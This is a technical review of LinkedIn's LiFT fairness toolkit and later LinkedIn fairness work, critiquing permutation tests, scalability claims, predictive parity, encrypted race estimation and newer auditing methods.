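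A more serious problem is that the researchers oversampled the test set to about ten million records so they could compare LiFT's speed on datasets of similar size. Each person would appear about 1,350 times on average. The paper doesn't specify whether the p-value came from the original or the enlarged data. Duplicates add no information, but a permutation test treats them as new people, which makes the p-value too small. If LiFT drew 100,000 records from the enlarged data, it would underestimate the standard deviation of the gap by a factor of nearly four. A gap of 2 points would then look significant, although with 7,400 people it could easily be due to chance.

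The gap in false positive rates is large enough to be significant either way. For the true positive rates, a test on ordinary yes-or-no predictions from the original data would give a p-value of about 0.01, and 1,000 shuffles would be very unlikely to give zero instead. However, the published rates look like average scores. They imply an average score of 30% for men and 12% for women, close to the actual shares of high earners, as expected from a logistic regression. Average scores vary less than yes-or-no predictions, so the original data could also have produced a p-value that rounds to zero.

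### How well the evidence supports the scalability claim

To measure the computing resources LiFT needs, Vasudevan and Kenthapadi computed the same 18 metrics by gender for the three LinkedIn datasets and the enlarged Adult data. They reported the results in gigabyte-hours, the memory used multiplied by the number of machines and the time taken. Computing the fairness metrics took about a tenth of the resources needed to score the test data, and several orders of magnitude less than training the model. This is useful evidence for engineers that adding LiFT to a workflow takes negligible extra resources.

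The experiment is weaker evidence about scale. Its largest dataset had 28 million records, far short of the billions that LiFT was designed for. The number of machines was constant, so the results do not show how much faster LiFT runs with more of them. The 18 metrics did not include a permutation test, which requires the most computation per record.

It is also not entirely clear how much of the work LiFT distributes. Twelve of the 18 metrics used benefit vectors. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi label the calculation of these vectors as distributed in a diagram, but according to the toolkit's documentation, it runs on samples sent to one machine, as the permutation test does.

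Vasudevan and Kenthapadi did not benchmark LiFT against other toolkits. They argue that single-machine toolkits might take very long or fail on large datasets, and that restricting LiFT to one machine would only compare the underlying technologies. This is a reasonable objection to running LiFT on a laptop, but not to comparing LiFT on a cluster with another toolkit on a laptop. McSherry, Isard and Murray argue in *Scalability! But at what COST?* (2015) that distributed systems should have to beat a competent single-threaded program. In one of their comparisons, a calculation on a graph of Twitter users took Spark 857 seconds on 128 processor cores, and took a single thread on a laptop 300 seconds.

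A similar comparison was possible for LiFT. After the join, each record needs only an ID, a label, a score and a group, which take about 18 bytes if stored compactly. The largest dataset's 28 million records would take about half a gigabyte, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. Engineers could have used Spark for the join and then passed the small table to an existing toolkit such as Aequitas. LiFT's permutation test already works in much the same way, except that it takes a sample.

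McSherry and colleagues accept that fitting into existing infrastructure can justify using a slower distributed system. LinkedIn's data and workflows were already on Spark, and keeping protected attributes there avoids copying sensitive data to another machine. The case for LiFT is stronger on convenience for companies that use Spark than on speed.

The LiFT paper also overlooked a competitor when it said that no existing toolkit met the need for scale or easy integration. Google had released a beta version of Fairness Indicators in 2019. Xu and Doshi (2019), in *Fairness Indicators*, describe how the tool compares error rates across groups, with confidence intervals, and can work from the output of any model. It runs on TensorFlow Model Analysis, a library that Mewald (2018), in *Introducing TensorFlow Model Analysis*, presented as able to scale from data that fits in memory to large distributed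 computations. The LiFT paper criticizes Google's What-If Tool for working only with TensorFlow but doesn't mention Fairness Indicators. LiFT may well have been the easier choice for LinkedIn, though, because using Fairness Indicators would have meant converting its data and adding another processing system, Apache Beam, to its workflows.

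## 2021 to 2026: use inside and outside LinkedIn, and newer tests

LinkedIn released LiFT as open-source software in August 2020 and said it was already using the toolkit. According to BigDATAwire (2020), the company had checked several training datasets before training models on them, and had spent a year using LiFT while developing a prototype classifier to detect harassment. VentureBeat's *LinkedIn open sources toolkit to measure AI model fairness* also reported that LiFT, unlike most existing toolkits, was not tied to a particular cloud environment.

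Tech Brew's *LinkedIn open sources algorithmic auditing toolkit* (2020) reported that LiFT was meant to catch biased behaviour by users as well as biased data. Stephen Lynch of LinkedIn gave the example of recruiters who had goals to hire more diverse candidates but clicked on other candidates' profiles.

LiFT can do only part of this. It can show that recruiters click on women's profiles less often than men's, but not whether the recruiters are biased or the candidates differ in some relevant way. If a model learns from those clicks, LiFT's accuracy metrics treat every click as the right answer, so a model that copies the recruiters' bias could look equally accurate for women and men.

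### A method for correcting rankings

In 2021 LiFT gained a method for changing a model's rankings as well as measuring them. Preetam Nandy and five colleagues described it in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (2021). It aims for equality of opportunity, the part of equalized odds that requires equal true positive rates.

A ranking has no single threshold, so the rates have to match at every possible one. This requires the truly positive people in each group to have the same distribution of scores. One way to do this is to replace each score with the fraction of truly positive people in the same group who score lower. If 0.6 is higher than the scores of 70% of truly positive women, and 0.7 is higher than those of 70% of truly positive men, a woman's 0.6 and a man's 0.7 both become 0.7.

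Vasudevan and Kenthapadi note in the toolkit's documentation that engineers can apply the method to finished scores without changing how they train the model. It can also account for position bias, users' tendency to respond to whatever is near the top. Its main practical drawback is that the ranking system must have data on each person's group.

LinkedIn tried similar ideas on People You May Know, which suggests members to connect with. The model had learned mostly from frequent visitors and favoured them. VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm* describes how the company reranked the suggestions to give qualified frequent and infrequent visitors equal representation. Infrequent visitors received 5.44% more invitations and made 4.8% more connections, without a major effect on frequent visitors. The article links this to LinkedIn's "Fairness Toolkit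 work" but doesn't name Nandy's method. Visit frequency is not a protected attribute, and LinkedIn said it still looked forward to measuring fairness by age, race and gender.

### Little sign of outside use

The last recorded change to LiFT's public code was in May 2023. The documentation recommends Spark 2.3.0, released in 2018, and gives instructions for Spark 2.4. Spark 3.0 came out two months before LiFT did, so a company running a current version of Spark would probably have to adapt the code.

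LinkedIn could still be using LiFT even if the public repository is inactive, because the company could maintain a private copy. The repository's stars and forks are also weak evidence of use, since people can bookmark (star) or copy (fork) a repository without running the software, and a company can run it without leaving a public trace.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists LiFT, but the entry repeats the toolkit's own documentation. No organisation outside LinkedIn appears to have said publicly that it uses LiFT. At Amazon, Kenthapadi worked on SageMaker Clarify, a commercial service for measuring bias in data and models. Its purpose is similar to LiFT's, but there is no evidence that it uses LiFT's code or the permutation test.

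### LinkedIn chooses predictive parity

LiFT provided many fairness metrics but no rule for choosing between them. LinkedIn made that choice in a framework for all its AI products, described in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Where AI allocates scarce opportunities, such as places in a recruiter's search results, the default is predictive parity, meaning that people with equal scores have equal outcome rates whatever their group. Where nothing is scarce, as when members browse job recommendations, the model must provide a minimum quality of service to every group.

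In one of the framework's examples, a recruiter sees a list of 80 men and 20 women. If women make up 20% of the qualified people, a model can satisfy predictive parity and still produce that list. Showing more women would require treating candidates differently because of their gender. LinkedIn treats that decision as part of a separate "product equity" strategy because, it says, AI engineers don't know enough about each product's context to make it.

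Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept that this can preserve the status quo and even harm underrepresented groups. If members of one group have rarely used the site, the model has data on few good outcomes for them. It gives them low scores and rarely shows them to anyone, so a highly qualified member of that group has little chance to prove the score wrong.

The researchers propose exploration, in which the system would use perhaps 5% of sessions to show people who might be qualified but about whom it has too little data, and the model would learn from the results. In a hypothetical example, a split of 75% men and 25% women gradually moves to 54% and 46%. The researchers acknowledge that if the split instead settled at 70% and 30%, they couldn't easily tell whether this reflected real outcomes or a model that had failed to learn. Exploration also doesn't help if the outcomes are biased,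 for instance because recruiters ignore qualified women they are shown.

The framework is the best evidence that LinkedIn kept using LiFT after 2020. Its architecture diagram shows LiFT's measurement algorithms inside a client-server system that lets model owners check a model's fairness without seeing anyone's demographic data.

### Testing predictive parity

The 2020 permutation test can compare precision, but equal precision is not the same as predictive parity, LinkedIn's default. Suppose a model selects people from group A who all score 0.9 and people from group B who all score 0.6, and both scores are accurate. Predictive parity holds, but precision is 90% in group A and 60% in group B. With enough data, the test would correctly detect this gap, even though the model meets LinkedIn's default.

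For predictive parity, LinkedIn's framework cites a different test, by DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*. It estimates the outcome rate near a given score s separately for each group:

r(s) = Σₘ (1/nₘ) Σᵢ YₘᵢKₘᵢ / Σₘ (1/nₘ) Σᵢ Kₘᵢ

Here m is a person, nₘ is that person's number of records, Y is a record's outcome, and K is a weight that is largest when the record's score is close to s. The analyst compares the groups' rates at several scores and corrects the p-values for the number of comparisons.

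Dividing by nₘ stops people with many records from dominating the result. In a simulation with 50,000 records in each group, group 1 had lower outcome rates than group 2 at the same scores. The researchers then added ten people to group 1, each with 1,000 records and unusually good outcomes. When every record counted equally, group 1 appeared to have the higher rates over most of the score range, but counting by person restored the correct order.

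The 2020 test has the same weakness if an analyst shuffles individual records. A natural fix would be to shuffle people, keeping each person's records together, and studentize the result. The newer paper doesn't discuss this and cites neither of the 2020 papers, although DiCiccio and Kinjal Basu worked on both tests. Its simulations measure how accurately the method estimates calibration error. Unlike the 2020 study, it doesn't report how often the method raises false alarms.

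### People Also Viewed

LinkedIn's published example of the framework is People Also Viewed, which recommends profiles similar to the one a member is looking at. Women with a given score had better real outcomes than men with the same score, so the model was underrating women. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues tried to close the gap without using gender, and then with it:

| Change | Remaining gap | AUC |
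|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 65.1% |
| Many more ordinary member features | 13.1% | 66.8% |
| Best automated selection of features | 10.7% | 65.5% |
| Gender as a feature | 2.8% | 65.0% |
| Scores recalibrated separately by gender | 0% | 66.3% |

The last method replaces each score with the estimated outcome rate for people of that gender with that score. The gap of zero comes from offline data, but the method also reduced the gap in a live experiment, where members took 2% more actions on the recommended profiles.

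The team also checked whether showing more women would expose them to harassment. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests under the new model and 20.3% under the old one, while their reports of unwanted requests fell from 47 to 46 per million. The paper reports finding no unintended consequences for women. An appendix shows that men's reports rose from 83 to 92 per million. This rise could easily be chance, since it would be statistically significant only with about 8 million requests in each arm of the experiment. The paper gives no sample sizes or margins of error for any of these rates, so the small fall in women's reports is not good evidence of safety either.

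### Measuring by race without recording it

All these methods require LinkedIn to know which group each person belongs to, but only about 6% of its US members have volunteered their race or ethnicity. In *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*, Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) explain that this group is too small for general fairness measurements and is unrepresentative. In an earlier analysis of the volunteers, 35% of white members were in senior roles, while the new system's estimate for white members in a random US sample was 23%.

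The new system estimates probabilities from a member's surname and postal area, using census tables:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

In one hypothetical example, a member named Diaz in a Californian postal area has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white. Diaz counts as 0.81 of a member in the Hispanic average and 0.13 in the white average. LinkedIn never assigns anyone a single race, and members can opt out.

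Two teams then calculate the averages without showing each other their data:

1. The responsible-AI team estimates the probabilities, encrypts them, and deletes the readable copy.
2. The teams match their records through doubly encrypted member IDs, then delete the IDs.
3. The product team supplies encrypted results for its model, such as a 1 for each false positive. The responsible-AI team multiplies these by the probabilities and adds them up, without being able to read them.
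4. The product team decrypts only the totals.

The system can match two datasets of 20 million records in under an hour. Its weakness is that uncertain labels make real gaps look smaller. Suppose a model makes errors for 10% of group A and 20% of group B. Half of the members have a 70% probability of being in A, the other half have a 30% probability, and both figures are accurate. If errors depend only on a person's actual group, the first half will have an error rate of 13% and the second half 17%. The weighted averages are then 14.2% for A and 15.8% for B, so the measured gap is 1.6 points instead of 10.

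LinkedIn's formula for the false positive rate is also a problem, because it divides the false positives by everyone in the group, not only by those who are truly negative. In the training-course example, where both groups had a false positive rate of 20%, LinkedIn's formula would give 10% for group A and 16% for group B, only because fewer people in group B finished the course. The formula measures the share of each group that is falsely flagged, but that share depends on prevalence as well as on the model's errors.

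### Why LinkedIn used the bootstrap

The 2024 paper reported two sample comparisons without significance tests. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, added a bootstrap. They chose it because standard formulas for significance need squares, square roots and division, and their encryption allows only addition and multiplication by known numbers. The bootstrap recalculates the encrypted totals for about 1,000 random resamples of the records. The product team then decrypts the totals and does the division.

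This explains why Osoba and colleagues rejected the standard formulas, but it doesn't rule out a permutation test. After the records are matched, the responsible-AI team holds unencrypted probabilities next to encrypted results. It could shuffle the probabilities and calculate each new total in the same way. The product team could then studentize the gaps after decryption. The paper doesn't mention permutation tests, so it's unclear whether LinkedIn compared the two methods.

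They also don't mention LiFT. This doesn't mean LinkedIn has abandoned it, since their system deals with race in one country and the company could still use LiFT for gender or other attributes. One planned addition, a test of predictive parity, does resemble LinkedIn's earlier work because it uses the same kind of regression as DiCiccio and Hsu's. By June 2026 LinkedIn had designed the test but not deployed it.

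The system reports a significant disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't all overlap. For two groups with equally precise estimates, this requires a gap about 1.4 times as large as an ordinary 5% test would, and reduces the false alarm rate to about 0.6%. With six groups there are 15 pairs to compare, so some strictness is reasonable. But the company could test each gap more directly by subtracting one group's average from the other's in each of the same resamples and calculating a confidence interval for the difference.

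LinkedIn found no significant racial disparity in either of the two ranking systems it tested this way. One test compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else, because there was too little data to compare every pair of groups. In the other, every group's ranking quality was below 80% of the figure for the full test data, probably because the measurement had to exclude people outside the US and in some states. The intervals also ignore errors in the estimates of race. Given how much uncertain labels can shrink a measured gap, these results are weak evidence that the systems treat all groups equally.

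The team used simulated results from 40,000 searches to confirm that encryption did not alter the calculations. But the team had made race independent of the outcomes in that data, so the check could not show whether the system would detect a real disparity.

### Repeated checks and many groups

Other researchers have continued to use simpler tests. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) splits its data into several parts, repeatedly trains a model on all but one, and measures fairness on the part left out. It then compares the results for black and white defendants with a t-test. Because the training sets overlap, the results are not independent, and a standard t-test can overstate the evidence for a gap. With ten parts, for example, any two models share eight-ninths of their training data.

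Two methods from 2023 address problems that the permutation test leaves open. The first problem is that repeated monitoring makes false alarms more likely. A company that tested a fair model on new data every week at the 5% level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg and colleagues, 2023) treats a fairness test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on the next results from each group. If the groups have equal averages, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who raises an alarm only at 20 dollars can therefore check after every new record, for as long as the model runs, and keep the total false alarm rate to at most 5%. Detecting a given gap this way usually takes more data than a single test with a planned sample size. Like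 the studentized permutation test, the method allows the groups to differ in ways other than their averages.

The second problem is testing many subgroups. Two genders, five age bands and six racial categories make 60 combinations. Testing each against everyone else at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms even if the model were equally accurate for all of them. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 60, which gives 0.0008. That is below the smallest p-value that 1,000 shuffles can produce, so an engineer would have to run many more shuffles before any gap could count as significant.

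Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to calculate limits on the gaps for all subgroups at once. Because these limits take account of how the subgroups overlap, they can be tighter than limits corrected only for the number of tests. They can also support the conclusion that a model disadvantages a particular subgroup by no more than a stated amount, which a non-significant permutation test can't do.
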